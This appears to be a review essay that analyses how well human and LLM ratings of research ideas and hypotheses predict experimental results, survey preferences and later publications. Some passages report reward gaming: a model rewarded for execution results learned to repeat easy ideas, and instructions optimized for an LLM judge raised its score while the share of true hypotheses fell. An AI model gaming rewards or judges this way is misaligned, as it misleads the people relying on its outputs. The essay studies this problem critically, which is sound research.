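The fall in novelty needs a different explanation, since running an experiment does not change what earlier papers contain. On the second form, papers up to December 2024 counted as existing work, five months more than on the first, but this applied to the human ideas too. One possibility is a halo effect, in which reviewers disappointed by the results also marked the idea down as less original. Novelty scores tended to fall further when effectiveness scores did (a correlation of 0.43 between the changes), and the correlation with the change in excitement was stronger, at 0.74. Another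 possibility is that a finished method looks plainer than its grand name in the proposal suggested.

### Weak ideas or weak execution?

*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), which compares economics papers by AI and by humans, suggests that idea quality and execution quality are largely separate, with a correlation of only 0.098. A single finished project is therefore weak evidence about the idea behind it.

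Random assignment should even this out between groups, although with 43 people it cannot do so perfectly. Reviewers rated both groups almost equally for faithfulness to the original ideas (6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas) and for code quality (3.58 out of 5 for both). The people working on AI ideas said they were slightly more familiar with their topics.

Researchers given AI ideas spent less time on them, averaging 94 hours against 113 for human ideas. Their papers also scored lower for soundness, which covers whether the experiments were well designed, at 4.73 against 5.38. The AI ideas may have received less careful work, but it is equally possible that the researchers lost interest after poor early results, or that the AI plans were harder to turn into good experiments. The shorter hours probably explain some of the gap in final scores, but nobody can tell how much from these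 data.

### What happened to the feasibility ratings

Reviewers rated feasibility before execution, but Si and colleagues did not ask for a second rating afterward. The evidence on feasibility is therefore whether people finished the projects and what they had to change.

Of the 66 researchers who started, 22 dropped out for personal reasons. Only one project ended because the idea was too vague, which had forced the researcher to invent parts of the method. The other 43 researchers finished a paper in an average of less than three weeks of full-time work, well within the one or two months that raters had imagined. This supports the panel's fairly high feasibility scores, but it was not a hard test, because the ideas were meant to be manageable from the start and the researchers could repair the plans.

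They repaired nearly all of them. Human ideas needed an average of 2.9 changes and AI ideas 3.1, but the kinds differed:

| Type of change | 19 human ideas | 24 AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 11 | 18 |
| Evaluation measure | 5 | 13 |
| Human evaluation replaced by automatic | 0 | 6 |
| Model tested | 10 | 12 |
| Wording of prompts | 13 | 7 |

One AI proposal relied on a set of ethical dilemmas that does not exist. Another included a comparison method that requires access to a model's inner workings, which commercial LLMs do not allow. A rater could have caught either problem with enough checking. Other problems appeared only when researchers carried out the projects. In the project on summarizing documents, the smaller freely available models kept producing output in the wrong format or getting stuck in endless loops, so the researcher reported results for a single commercial model.

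A feasibility score of 6 or 7 thus seems to mean that a competent person could complete some version of the project, not that the plan would work as written. A better test would compare each idea's feasibility rating with the hours and changes the project later required.

Vagueness deserves more attention than one abandoned project suggests, because raters can easily judge a vague idea feasible when each fills the gaps in their own way. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a proposal defines its core method well enough for someone to implement it faithfully. In trials with working code, filling a gap in the description could help that part to be implemented more faithfully. Raters could ask whether the method is defined well enough as a separate question from cost and difficulty.

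A smaller test in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) also casts doubt on feasibility ratings, in this case by an LLM. It compared two revisions of each of 26 early research ideas. One revision had been carried out in a real paper, and an LLM had written the other without testing anything. The LLM judge saw both without results and rated the untested revision more feasible in 16 pairs and the executed one in 8. In the other two pairs, its choice depended on which revision came first. The difference could be due to chance, and the untested ideas may really be easier to carry out. But the judge showed no sign of recognizing which projects had been completed.

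Feasibility also depends on who implements the idea. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns ideas into code and runs the code without human help. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet implemented its own ideas for improving a method of training models in mathematics, 84% produced a valid result. When GPT-5 implemented the same ideas, only 42% did. On a second task, the figures were 90% and 78%. A single feasibility score for each set of ideas could not have been right for both models. These completion rates can understate feasibility, since a bug counts as failure, but they can also overstate it, since code can run without doing what the idea described.

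Judging ideas only by execution also has a drawback. The same team trained a model to propose ideas by rewarding good experimental results and giving no reward for failed runs. The average result improved but the best did not, because the model learned to repeat ideas that were easy to implement. By the end, two simple changes accounted for 119 of every 128 proposals on one task, up from 51 at the start.

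### Predictions for hundreds of small experiments

When experiments are small, running them automatically lets researchers compare predictions with results on a larger scale. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had LLMs propose 288 changes to programs for eight tasks, such as predicting taxi fares or identifying dog breeds. Five models then predicted the exact score each program would get after the change, rather than rating the idea's general promise. The researchers compared these predictions with the real scores for 269 of the ideas.

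The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49 (a correlation of 0.70). The weakest, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas.

The tasks differ too much to compare people with models, even though this result looks far better than the 0.17 and 0.02 for the human reviewers' predictions of effectiveness. The models saw the existing program, its current score and usually the code for the change, and had to predict one number from a run of at most 15 minutes. The researchers had also asked for half of the ideas to look reasonable but make the score worse. That spreads out the outcomes and makes good and bad ideas easier to tell apart than if every idea were meant to help.

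Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of changes, because large real changes went with smaller predicted ones. But someone choosing an experiment has only the prediction and needs to estimate the real change from it. The slope for that estimate is R² divided by the slope they report, which for Opus 5.5 is 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.8. When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 10 points, the real gain therefore averaged about 8. The same calculation gives between 0.6 and 0.7 for the other models, so given the prediction, all of them overestimated the change somewhat.

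The study also gives some evidence that an idea's result depends little on which person or model implements it. Two models each implemented the same 66 ideas, and 58 gave nearly the same result both times. Most of the other eight were open-ended ideas that left important choices to the implementer, or ideas whose run failed for one of the two models. But a precise change to a short program is much easier to reproduce than a 100-hour project, so this does not settle how much the 43 researchers' skill mattered.

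Most laboratories run only the ideas they rate highly, so they never learn how the rejected ones would have turned out. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) avoided this by having an LLM agent attempt all 415 small experiments that six models had proposed from seven recent NLP papers, including those the models ranked last. Three LLM auditors then reviewed the results and judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. They judged only 73 of those to also be non-obvious and go beyond the original paper.

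The models' top choices matched the auditors' favorite more often than random picks would. But Kanke could not show that they did better than choosing the first experiment the model wrote down. The models' forecasts of success did beat forecasts based only on the overall success rate, so they contained some information. Because the auditors were also LLMs, the study tests the models against other LLMs' judgments as well as measured results.

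## Thousands of scientists rate how likely a hypothesis is to be true

Most of the ideas that researchers carried out in those studies were methods, so the results provide little evidence about plausibility ratings, which apply to claims about the world. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of scientists to rate the plausibility of hypotheses that LLMs had derived from the puzzles in the scientists' own recent papers.

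### From a preprint to five hypotheses

The study started from 121,640 preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review), all from after 2023. About 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. Bao and colleagues left out arXiv preprints because they are probably in LLMs' training data, so the models could repeat their hypotheses from memory.

For each paper, an LLM summarized the background and ended with the question the paper tried to answer. One question was why gut bacteria shorten the lives of fruit flies in some studies and lengthen them in others. The paper's answer was that the effect depends on how much protein the flies eat. The summary had to leave this answer out, so Bao and colleagues discarded any summary with a sentence too similar to the paper's hypotheses. Two annotators then checked 300 summaries. One found no hint of the answer's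 direction in 92% of them, and the other found none in 82%.

Twenty-six LLMs proposed hypotheses from the summaries alone. For the fruit flies, o4-mini proposed that gut bacteria shorten life by speeding up damage to the gut wall. Each author received five hypotheses that differed as much as possible. At least two came from models that reason at length before answering, and at least two from models that do not.

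Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 scientists. About 6% of them (6,749) took part, and 5,259 gave 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

Before rating anything, participants had to answer three practice questions correctly, one for each criterion. For probability, they had to pick which of two claims is more likely to be true, that regular exercise lowers the risk of heart disease or that drinking two liters of soda a day improves older adults' memory. Anyone who reads the definitions should pass, so the test screens out people who misunderstood a criterion, but it can't show whether two scientists mean the same thing by a rating of 6.

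Bao and colleagues also dropped participants who barely remembered their own paper, and answers that looked careless, such as giving identical ratings throughout and finishing in under two minutes (the average was 15 minutes). In all, 1,490 participants (22.1%) contributed no usable ratings, some because they had quit early.

Nearly all authors (99.7%) accepted the summary of their paper's background and puzzle, meaning that they did not choose the lowest of four options, "hallucinations". Acceptance did not require full approval, since the figure also counts any who said the summary was OK but deviated somewhat from what they had done.

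### What a 1, a 5 and a 9 meant

Scientists rated novelty, feasibility and probability from 1 to 9. The form described three of the nine scores, shortened here:

| Criterion | 1 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty: does it add new, unseen and interesting ideas to the given background? | Rephrases the background | Some new ideas, but expected ones | Stands out, reasons unconventionally, and could have important implications if confirmed |
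| Feasibility: can someone measure the variables and test the claim? | Variables are unclear and nobody could measure them | Variables are identifiable but poorly defined, so only a rough test comes to mind | Clear relationship between measurable variables, and experiments come readily to mind |
| Probability: how believable does it sound, given existing knowledge or its own logic? | Incoherent, logically flawed and very likely false | "an equal chance of being true or false" | Very likely true, even without a test |

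After rating all five hypotheses, the scientists said how likely they would be to study each one for a new paper, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). Bao and colleagues call this "willingness to pursue".

Feasibility here means testability and does not include cost. The red-lamp hypothesis would get a 9 because lamps and falls are easy to define and count. A trial of the same lamps in every hospital in the country would also get a 9, even though it would cost far more.

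An advantage of the probability scale over most rating scales is that a 5 has a numerical meaning. If raters use the scale correctly, about half of the hypotheses they rate 5 should turn out to be true.

The lower end of the scale is less clear, because a 1 requires a hypothesis to be both incoherent and very likely false. The claim about soda and memory is coherent but very likely false, so a rater could reasonably give it a 1 or a 3.

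The instruction that a probable hypothesis "should be intuitive" is a bigger problem, because true claims can be counterintuitive. In the early 1980s, most specialists found it hard to believe that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and under this definition they would have been right to rate the idea low. Because the novelty scale reserves its top score for unconventional reasoning, the wording alone makes it hard for a hypothesis to score 9 on both criteria.

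### What scientists wanted to work on

Some scientists give every hypothesis a high score. If they also say they would pursue every hypothesis, probability ratings and willingness to pursue will be correlated across the whole sample, even if no scientist is more willing to pursue the hypotheses they rate as more probable.

Bao and colleagues avoided this by splitting each rating into the scientist's own average and the distance from that average. If a scientist gives five hypotheses 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 for probability, the average is 5 and the last hypothesis is 2 points above it. A regression then estimates how willingness changes when a hypothesis is above that scientist's usual level on one criterion and the other ratings stay the same. In words:

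willingness = baseline + 0.31 × (probability above own average) + 0.13 × (feasibility above own average) + 0.12 × (novelty above own average) + terms for the scientist's averages, field, seniority, earlier work with AI and similarity to their own hypotheses + noise

A hypothesis rated 2 points more probable should thus score about 0.6 points higher on the seven-point willingness scale, while one rated 2 points more novel should score about 0.25 points higher. The standard error of each weight is 0.006, so chance can't explain the larger weight on probability.

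Bao and colleagues conclude that scientists are risk-averse and favor probable hypotheses over novel ones. The weight for novelty is still positive, so scientists preferred the more novel of two equally probable and feasible hypotheses. But a hypothesis that is 1 point less probable has to be about 2.6 points more novel to be equally attractive.

Risk aversion is also only one possible reason for the large weight on probability. A scientist who avoids incoherent hypotheses but is happy to take risks on coherent ones would produce a positive weight too, because incoherent hypotheses score 1 for probability. Estimating separate weights for probability scores above and below 5 would help to distinguish these explanations. If scientists are risk-averse, their willingness should keep rising as the probability score goes from 5 to 9.

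A halo effect could also inflate the weights. Subtracting each scientist's average corrects for scientists who rate everything generously, but not for a scientist who likes one hypothesis and therefore rates it higher on every criterion. "Believable" is probably the closest of the three criteria to plain approval, so a halo effect might raise its weight most.

The three criteria and similarity together explain about 30% of the differences in willingness among one scientist's hypotheses. The rest is partly noise, but it must also include reasons the form did not cover, such as whether the topic interests the scientist. Scientists can admire an original idea without wanting to spend a year on it, which may be why originality counted about as much as effectiveness in the Duke scientists' overall quality scores, while novelty counted for so little here.

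### Hypotheses that resemble the rater's own

Bao and colleagues measured how closely the LLMs' hypotheses resembled each author's own, which they had already extracted. They used a model that turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. They then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts.

Among hypotheses rated by the same scientist, one with a similarity 0.1 higher scored 0.34 points higher for probability, 0.23 higher for feasibility and 0.32 lower for novelty. The weights in the regression show what this does to willingness:

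- higher probability: 0.34 × 0.31 = +0.11
- higher feasibility: 0.23 × 0.13 = +0.03
- lower novelty: −0.32 × 0.12 = −0.04
- similarity itself, with all three ratings equal: +0.13

The total is about +0.23 points, more than half of it from a preference that the three ratings do not account for.

Probability explains far more of the variation in willingness than similarity does. Dividing each coefficient by its standard error allows a fairer comparison, and gives about 50 for probability and about 11 for similarity. The paper calls similarity the strongest single correlate of willingness because its coefficient of 1.28 is the largest, but that coefficient describes a rise of a full 1.0 in similarity, while the others describe a rise of one point on a nine-point scale. The similarity coefficient also changes to 7.9 with a different text model and to 0.68 with another way of comparing the texts.

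Rating familiar hypotheses as more probable may be a bias, but these raters had already done the research. A biologist whose experiments showed that diet decides whether gut bacteria shorten a fly's life has good reason to give a high probability to a nearly identical hypothesis from an LLM. Scores for such hypotheses reflect results the rater already has, rather than a judgment made before any test.

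The novelty ratings support the same conclusion. The form told scientists to compare each hypothesis with the background summary, which did not contain their own hypotheses, so a hypothesis that repeated theirs should have counted as new. Such hypotheses scored lower on novelty, which suggests that many scientists compared them with everything they knew.

The extra willingness at equal ratings is better evidence that people prefer their own ideas, but it could still have a practical cause, since a laboratory that already keeps the right flies can start sooner. It would help to have a second laboratory in the same specialty rate the same hypotheses, because its members would know the subject but wouldn't have proposed the authors' answer.

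In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals at a leading university, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. This result and the previous one can both be right, though they seem opposed, because reviewers don't necessarily agree with a proposal in their own field. Specialists may see more faults in other people's plans, but they have less to object to when a plan resembles their own.

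In the same experiment, evaluators ranked more novel proposals lower. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary of an earlier version of the paper, a proposal one standard deviation more novel ranked 4.5 percentile points lower, and doubts about feasibility could explain only a minority of this drop. Scientists in the survey by Bao and colleagues slightly favored more novel hypotheses, but only among those they found equally probable. The grant evaluators may have ranked novel proposals lower partly because they found them less plausible.

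### Senior scientists and different fields

Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, although they did not rate them significantly lower. The most cited scientists in a field were 0.16 points less willing than the least cited scientists who gave the same ratings. This difference is small on a seven-point scale, about the same as half a point of probability.

Bao and colleagues compared the associations directly and found that seniority was more strongly related to willingness than to ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability (P < 0.001 for the three comparisons together). They made this comparison because a significant association with willingness and insignificant ones with the ratings would not prove that the associations differ.

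They describe this as a residual reluctance to pursue AI-generated ideas, but it might have little to do with AI. The head of a large laboratory probably has more unfinished projects than a new postdoctoral fellow and may be less likely to start another, whoever suggests it. The scientists didn't rate any hypotheses by other people, so the survey can't separate the two explanations.

Willingness was also about 8% (0.23 points) higher in medicine than in social science, which implies that social scientists averaged about 2.9 out of 7. Nearly all of this gap comes from well-cited researchers. The gap was 0.37 points among the most-cited third of scientists and 0.04 among the least-cited third.

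Probability mattered somewhat more in biology and medicine (a weight of 0.33 in both) than in social science (0.27). Bao and colleagues suggest that risky ideas are less attractive in the life sciences because failed experiments cost more there. This explanation is reasonable, but the survey did not measure costs.

Social scientists gave the LLMs' hypotheses the lowest average ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability, though the differences were small. Bao and colleagues think this may be because social science has many competing theories, so a hypothesis that makes sense in one tradition may not convince someone from another. They found little support for the explanation that the models had seen too little social science in training, since its vocabulary was at least as common in a sample of LLM training text as that of biology or chemistry. They also found little support for the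 idea that the models were just repeating common sense about human behavior. In that case the hypotheses should have seemed obvious but probable, but social scientists rated them low on probability too.

Social scientists may simply be stricter raters. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that scientists using the same form may apply different standards, but reply that their main analyses compare hypotheses rated by the same scientist. Differences in strictness therefore don't undermine the finding that probability outweighs novelty, but they could distort comparisons of average ratings between fields. Differences in how much of the scale raters use could also affect the weights. If biologists rate probability between 4 and 6 while social scientists use 2 to 8, each point represents a larger difference in biology and will get a larger weight.

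One remedy would be to have scientists in every field rate a few of the same hypotheses on a subject they all know something about, such as sleep or exercise. If social scientists also rated these lower than other scientists did, their low ratings would reflect the raters more than the LLMs.

### Why the most probable hypothesis may not be worth testing

Scientists usually hope to learn something from a test, and confirming what everyone already believed teaches them little. Information theory measures the surprise of an outcome in bits:

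surprise = log₂(1 / probability of the outcome)

An outcome with a probability of 50% carries 1 bit of surprise. The table applies this measure to three hypotheses, assuming a test shows with certainty whether each is true. The last column averages the surprise of the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

| Probability that the hypothesis is true | Surprise if true | Surprise if false | Expected surprise |
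|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10% | 3.32 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

Ranking by plausibility puts a hypothesis rated 90% likely to be true ahead of those rated 50% and 10%. On average, however, testing the 90% hypothesis reveals less than half as much as testing the 50% one, and no more than testing the 10% one. Confirming the 10% hypothesis would be about 22 times as surprising as confirming the 90% one.

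A result can be surprising without being important. The chance that the hospital's next patient was born on an even date is close to 50%, but nobody needs to know the answer. Choosing between ideas therefore also means considering how much each would matter if true. Suppose the hospital has 300 night-time falls a year. Non-slip socks have a 90% chance of preventing 6 of them, and red lamps have a 10% chance of preventing 100. The expected benefit is 5.4 falls prevented for the socks and 10 for the lamps. Ranking by plausibility alone would put the socks first, however many falls the lamps could prevent.

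Real tests rarely settle a question completely, so it matters what the surprise refers to. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) distinguishes the improbability of an observation from the change it causes in someone's beliefs, which researchers call Bayesian surprise. Suppose a small trial raises the probability that the lamps work from 10% to 40%. By the standard formula, the change in belief is

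0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.1) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.9) = 0.45 bits

which is far less than the 3.32 bits of a conclusive success. A faulty counter that reports a thousand falls in one night would be a very improbable observation, but it should not change anyone's mind about the lamps.

*AutoDiscovery* (2025), a system that searches for hypotheses automatically, uses Bayesian surprise to decide which ones to follow up. It favors hypotheses whose test results most changed an LLM's belief in them. To estimate that belief, it asks the LLM many times whether a hypothesis is true, both before and after the LLM is given the test results. If 3 of 10 answers are "true" beforehand, the estimated probability is (3 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 33%. The added 1 and 2 stop a few unanimous answers from counting as certainty.

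Whether a result is surprising depends on what the judge already knows. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that AutoDiscovery asks for each prior belief without taking its earlier discoveries into account, so a hypothesis that follows from one of them can count as a surprise again. Experts reviewed hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had labeled surprising in two domains. They agreed that earlier results would have been informative for 13 of 44 hypotheses in one domain and 8 of 32 in the other. Plausibility scores are also hard to interpret without knowing what evidence the rater had, and the scientists in the survey could draw on their own unpublished notes and finished experiments.

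A hypothesis that predicts no effect is often the most likely to be true. For the red lamps, "the lamps make no difference" is probably more likely than a one-third reduction in falls. Such a hypothesis can still be worth testing when most people expect an effect. In the survey's fruit-fly example, the model Gemma 3 12B generated the hypothesis that gut bacteria have no effect on lifespan once all flies absorb the same nutrients, which would explain the conflicting studies.

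Authors predicted the absence of an effect in only 0.8% of papers, and nearly every model did so in fewer than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors made such a prediction, none of the models did. The paper's title refers both to this and to how rarely LLM judges reject an idea. The ratings therefore show how plausible scientists find claims that something has an effect, but give little evidence of how they would judge claims that it has none.

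### Raters who knew the source

The survey told scientists that an AI had written every hypothesis. It also warned them that some might be "intentionally weak", and the invitation mentioned that some people in a pilot study had found the ideas plausible but vague. Any of this could have lowered the scores.

Other research suggests that labels affect how people judge text. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, reviews experiments in which people preferred AI-written answers until they learned the source, and rated the same text higher when it was labeled "Human" than when it was labeled "AI". To isolate such an effect, *Know Your Author* (2026) gave readers AI-written stories with randomly assigned labels: human-written, AI-written or none. The survey could similarly have told half of the scientists that the hypotheses came from a colleague. That would also have shown whether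 senior scientists are reluctant to pursue AI-generated ideas or new ideas in general.

The label probably biased comparisons between hypotheses less, because all five carried it. But suspicion could still have changed what scientists looked for. Someone who expects an LLM to make convincing mistakes may pay more attention to whether a claim is true than to whether it is new.

The response rate was 6%, so the participants may also have had unusual views. Bao and colleagues found no significant differences between participants and the other invited scientists in age, publications, citations or earlier work involving AI, and weighting the answers to match everyone invited hardly changed the results. But none of these variables measures enthusiasm for AI or hostility to it. Both may have motivated people to respond, since the pilot study drew offers of collaboration and abusive messages.

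The average scores are also out of date as a measure of how good LLMs' hypotheses are. The 26 models include GPT-4o, o3 and Llama 3.1, all much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. How scientists weigh probability against novelty should depend less on which model wrote the hypotheses.

In general only one scientist rated each hypothesis, and nobody rated the same one twice, so the survey can't show how far two experts would agree on a hypothesis's probability or whether one expert would give the same rating again. The ratings do contain some information, because a model trained on them predicted other scientists' preferences better than chance. But as with the panel of NLP researchers, only the averages and weights are precise, not the individual scores.

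Bao and colleagues didn't test the hypotheses either. Scientists preferred ideas they considered probable, but the survey can't show whether those ideas were true more often than the ones they rejected.

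## Ratings checked against known answers and later papers

Testing all the hypotheses that scientists rated for Bao and colleagues would take thousands of new studies, but researchers can check such ratings in two quicker ways. They can ask an LLM for hypotheses about experiments whose results are already recorded in a table. They can also generate ideas from an earlier year's literature and look for them in papers published since.

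### Hypotheses about a finished table

*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) uses two public tables. NAS-Bench-201 lists the accuracy of 15,625 small image-recognition networks on three sets of images. Each network has six connections, each with one of five operations, including "none", which removes the connection. HPOBench lists results for 30,000 settings of a simpler kind of network.

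One hypothesis was that putting a certain image filter on connection 2 helps less when connection 0 is missing. Yang and Shi compared the filter's average effect in the 2,500 networks without connection 0 with its average effect in the 10,000 others. The effect was smaller in the networks without connection 0, by 1.93, 2.73 and 2.57 percentage points on the three sets of images. They had decided beforehand that the difference must reach 2 points on all three sets. The first fell short by 0.07 points, so the hypothesis counts as false.

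Only 198 of the 1,740 possible hypotheses of this form are true for NAS-Bench-201 (11%), and 41 of 296 for HPOBench (14%).

Without seeing the tables, four language models rated every possible hypothesis by dividing 100% among a higher effect, a lower effect and no meaningful difference. The first two columns show how often a model rated a randomly chosen true hypothesis above a randomly chosen false one.

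| Model | True above false, NAS-Bench-201 | True above false, HPOBench | Average probability of "no difference", NAS-Bench-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91% | 95% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88% | 93% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 69% | 70% |

The best models' plausibility ratings were very good at ranking, but their probabilities were inaccurate. GPT-6 Astra's probabilities implied a difference in 76% of cases, while the table shows a difference in 23%. The prompt's wording may explain part of the gap, because it specified a "practically meaningful margin" but not the 2-point threshold. With a 1-point threshold, the table would show a difference in 48% of cases.

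Ranking all possible hypotheses well also doesn't guarantee ranking a shortlist well. When Sonnet drafted 30 hypotheses that it judged plausible, its separate ratings put a true one above a false one only 51% of the time. The list already left out the hypotheses it found implausible, which it could otherwise have ranked last. Someone choosing among an LLM's proposals is usually working from a list filtered in the same way.

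### True hypotheses that other models doubted

Yang and Shi also tested whether a model can pick out hypotheses that are true but not obvious. Sonnet either wrote ten hypotheses directly or drafted 30 and kept ten in a second step. In one version of that step, it kept those most likely to be true, and in another, those it believed but expected other models to doubt. Each method ran 24 times.

The other Claude models served as a panel. Yang and Shi adjusted the panel's ratings to fit the actual truth rates across the whole table, then compared the adjusted ratings with what they found. The expected shares below are derived from the scores they report, all for NAS-Bench-201.

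| How the model produced ten hypotheses | Panel expected true | Found true |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, directly | 68% | 79% |
| Sonnet, kept the likeliest of 30 | 73% | 82% |
| Sonnet, kept those others would doubt | 54% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra, directly | 69% | 69% |
| GPT-6 Astra, after seeing 100 results | 33% | 50% |

Looking for doubted hypotheses did not make Sonnet's choices less accurate. They were true about as often as its safest choices, although the panel had expected far fewer to be true. (GPT-6 Astra's 100 results came from nearly the same measurements that decided the truth, so its last row is closer to sampling the answers than to forecasting them.)

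Sonnet's gain depends on a few hypotheses that came up repeatedly. Its 240 choices included only 93 different hypotheses, and without the ten that contributed most, the advantage over direct generation almost disappears. The largest contribution came from avoiding the filter hypothesis, which the panel had considered 97% likely but which missed the threshold by 0.07 points. The advantage remains with a 1-point threshold, under which that hypothesis is true. Sonnet may not have followed its instructions, since in separate ratings it gave a probability of at least 55% to only 27% of the hypotheses it kept.

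The tables can also reveal a bad optimization target. Yang and Shi had an optimizer rewrite the instructions to raise the score from an LLM judge of novelty and quality. With Opus on HPOBench, the judge's score rose from 8.2 to 10.0 out of 20, while the share of true hypotheses fell from 90% to 42%. The new instructions banned two kinds of hypothesis as too obvious, and on NAS-Bench-201 these were the kinds most often true. This result comes from a single set of instructions, so others optimized for a judge's score might reduce the share of true hypotheses less.

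It is uncertain how far these results apply to ordinary research. Both tables are public, so the models may have been trained on them or on papers about them. Every hypothesis also had to fit a form that Yang and Shi could list in advance, which rules out a new concept or an unfamiliar mechanism. Such tables exist where experiments are cheap and standardized enough to run thousands of times, but there is none covering every kind of lamp in every hospital.

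### Looking for ideas in later papers

Time-split evaluation needs only dated publications. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, applied it to 200 ideas on ten AI topics, in four steps:

1. **Choose a cut-off date.** Jiang chose June 2023.
2. **Generate ideas from earlier papers.** The model Llama 3.3 wrote 100 ideas with access to papers from before the cut-off, and 100 more from the topic names alone.
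3. **Match the ideas to later papers.** A text model compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from June 2023 to December 2025. An idea matched a paper if the paper was among the 20 most similar and their cosine similarity was at least 0.96.
4. **Weight the matches by impact.** Each idea received the impact score of its best match, or zero if it had none.

The impact score is

impact = 0.6 × citations (scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if the paper appeared at a top conference

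A conference paper with a tenth as many citations as the most cited paper in the pool scores about 0.06 + 0.4 = 0.46, while a paper published elsewhere with half as many as that top paper scores 0.30.

The ideas written with access to papers averaged 0.297, and 81% had a match. The others averaged 0.119, and 42% had a match. An LLM judge rated the two groups almost the same for overall quality (7.44 against 7.40 out of 10).

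Citations matter less to these scores than the formula suggests. The median score with access to papers was 0.403, almost exactly the conference bonus. So the typical idea in that group scored well because it resembled at least one paper from a top conference, and it had up to 20 chances to do so.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism*, asked for a closer match. Their system reads papers on a topic in two-month batches, updates its notes and proposes about three hypotheses per batch. GPT-4o then scores how well the hypotheses match papers from 2025 onward. A score of at least 6 out of 10 counts as a hit and is supposed to require a similar problem, method and predicted result.

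Across 50 machine-learning topics, 5.8% of the system's hypotheses were hits, compared with 3.0% for a simpler method that gave a model all the papers at once. The system had at least one hit on 36 topics, and the simpler method on 15. One hit proposed using LLMs to write examples of unfamiliar text, then training a classifier on them to recognize text it can't classify reliably. A February 2025 paper described a similar method.

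### Why novel ideas score badly

Among the ideas in Jiang's study that were written with access to papers, those the LLM judge rated more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores (rank correlation −0.29, P = 0.003). For ideas written without that access, the correlation was −0.14 and not significant. Jiang concludes that LLMs overvalue ideas that merely sound novel.

That may be true, but the scoring method would produce a negative correlation even if the novelty ratings were perfect. An idea far from all existing papers will usually be far from next year's papers too, because most of those extend existing work. Other time-split studies show the same pattern. Tao and colleagues built a second version of their system. An LLM judge rated its hypotheses more original (5.64 against 4.20 out of 10), but only 1.4% of them were hits. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026) describes another hypothesis generator,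 and its hypotheses labeled as already existing turned up in later papers more often than those labeled new.

Tao and colleagues also report that hypotheses prompted by several papers reaching similar conclusions were hits 3.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for those prompted by a contradiction. It is unclear which hypotheses the 3.8% describes, because in their detailed table for the second version, all 12 hits came from other prompts. Tao and colleagues warn that using the system uncritically could lead to herding, since it predicts best when a field is already converging and another paper adds least.

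### What the model already knew

A cut-off date limits what a system can look up, but the model's training data may include later papers. Jiang's model had training data up to December 2023, six months after the cut-off. The training data should end before the later papers begin, so this gap is not the safety margin Jiang calls it. One of the showcased matches, a method for guiding image generators called IP-Adapter, was posted in August 2023, so the training data could have included text about it. Of the later papers, those from these six months have also had the most time to collect citations.

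Leakage also affects how far ahead a prediction seems to be. Tao and colleagues report that the simulated dates of their hits were an average of 404 days before the matching papers. The hypothesis about unfamiliar text is dated May 2024, 280 days before its match. But the paper is vague about when the training data end for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that wrote the hypothesis. It gives a cut-off of 2024 or earlier, then describes the model as predating the second quarter of 2025. If the data run to late 2024, they may include most of what researchers published in those 280 days. If they run into 2025, they may even include the matching paper. Three of the four hits that the paper describes match papers from January or February 2025. The fourth is safer evidence because its match dates from February 2026.

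Simple checks miss much of what a model may remember from later papers. Liu and colleagues asked five models about ten later papers and found no reliable recall, but they acknowledge that a model could still remember a method in other words. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) uses a check that flags an answer only if it contains a name first released after the cut-off, so a model that remembers the idea but not its name would pass. *ShadowMiner v1* points out that a model that never saw a paper may still have seen an earlier preprint of it.

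*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a better test, which splits the later papers at the date when a model's training data end. If the model were drawing on papers it had seen in training, its ideas should match those from before that date better. After adjusting for how similar human papers from each period were to one another, the ideas matched the earlier papers better in 9 of 16 comparisons, about what chance would give. This suggests that memory wasn't helping the one model tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

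Leakage can have the largest effect on the predictions that look most impressive. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), researchers deliberately gave one of two otherwise similar models information from after the cut-off. The more they leaked, the more that model's forecasts of real events improved, mainly on hard questions.

### False matches and missing ones

Jiang's matching method distinguishes poorly between papers, because nearly all AI texts had similarities between 0.91 and 0.98. At a threshold of 0.93, almost every idea had a match, and access to papers multiplied the average score by only 1.1, compared with 3.8 at a threshold of 0.965. The direction of the result is therefore more trustworthy than its size. Jiang also notes that the text model mainly detects shared topics and may miss a shared method described in different words.

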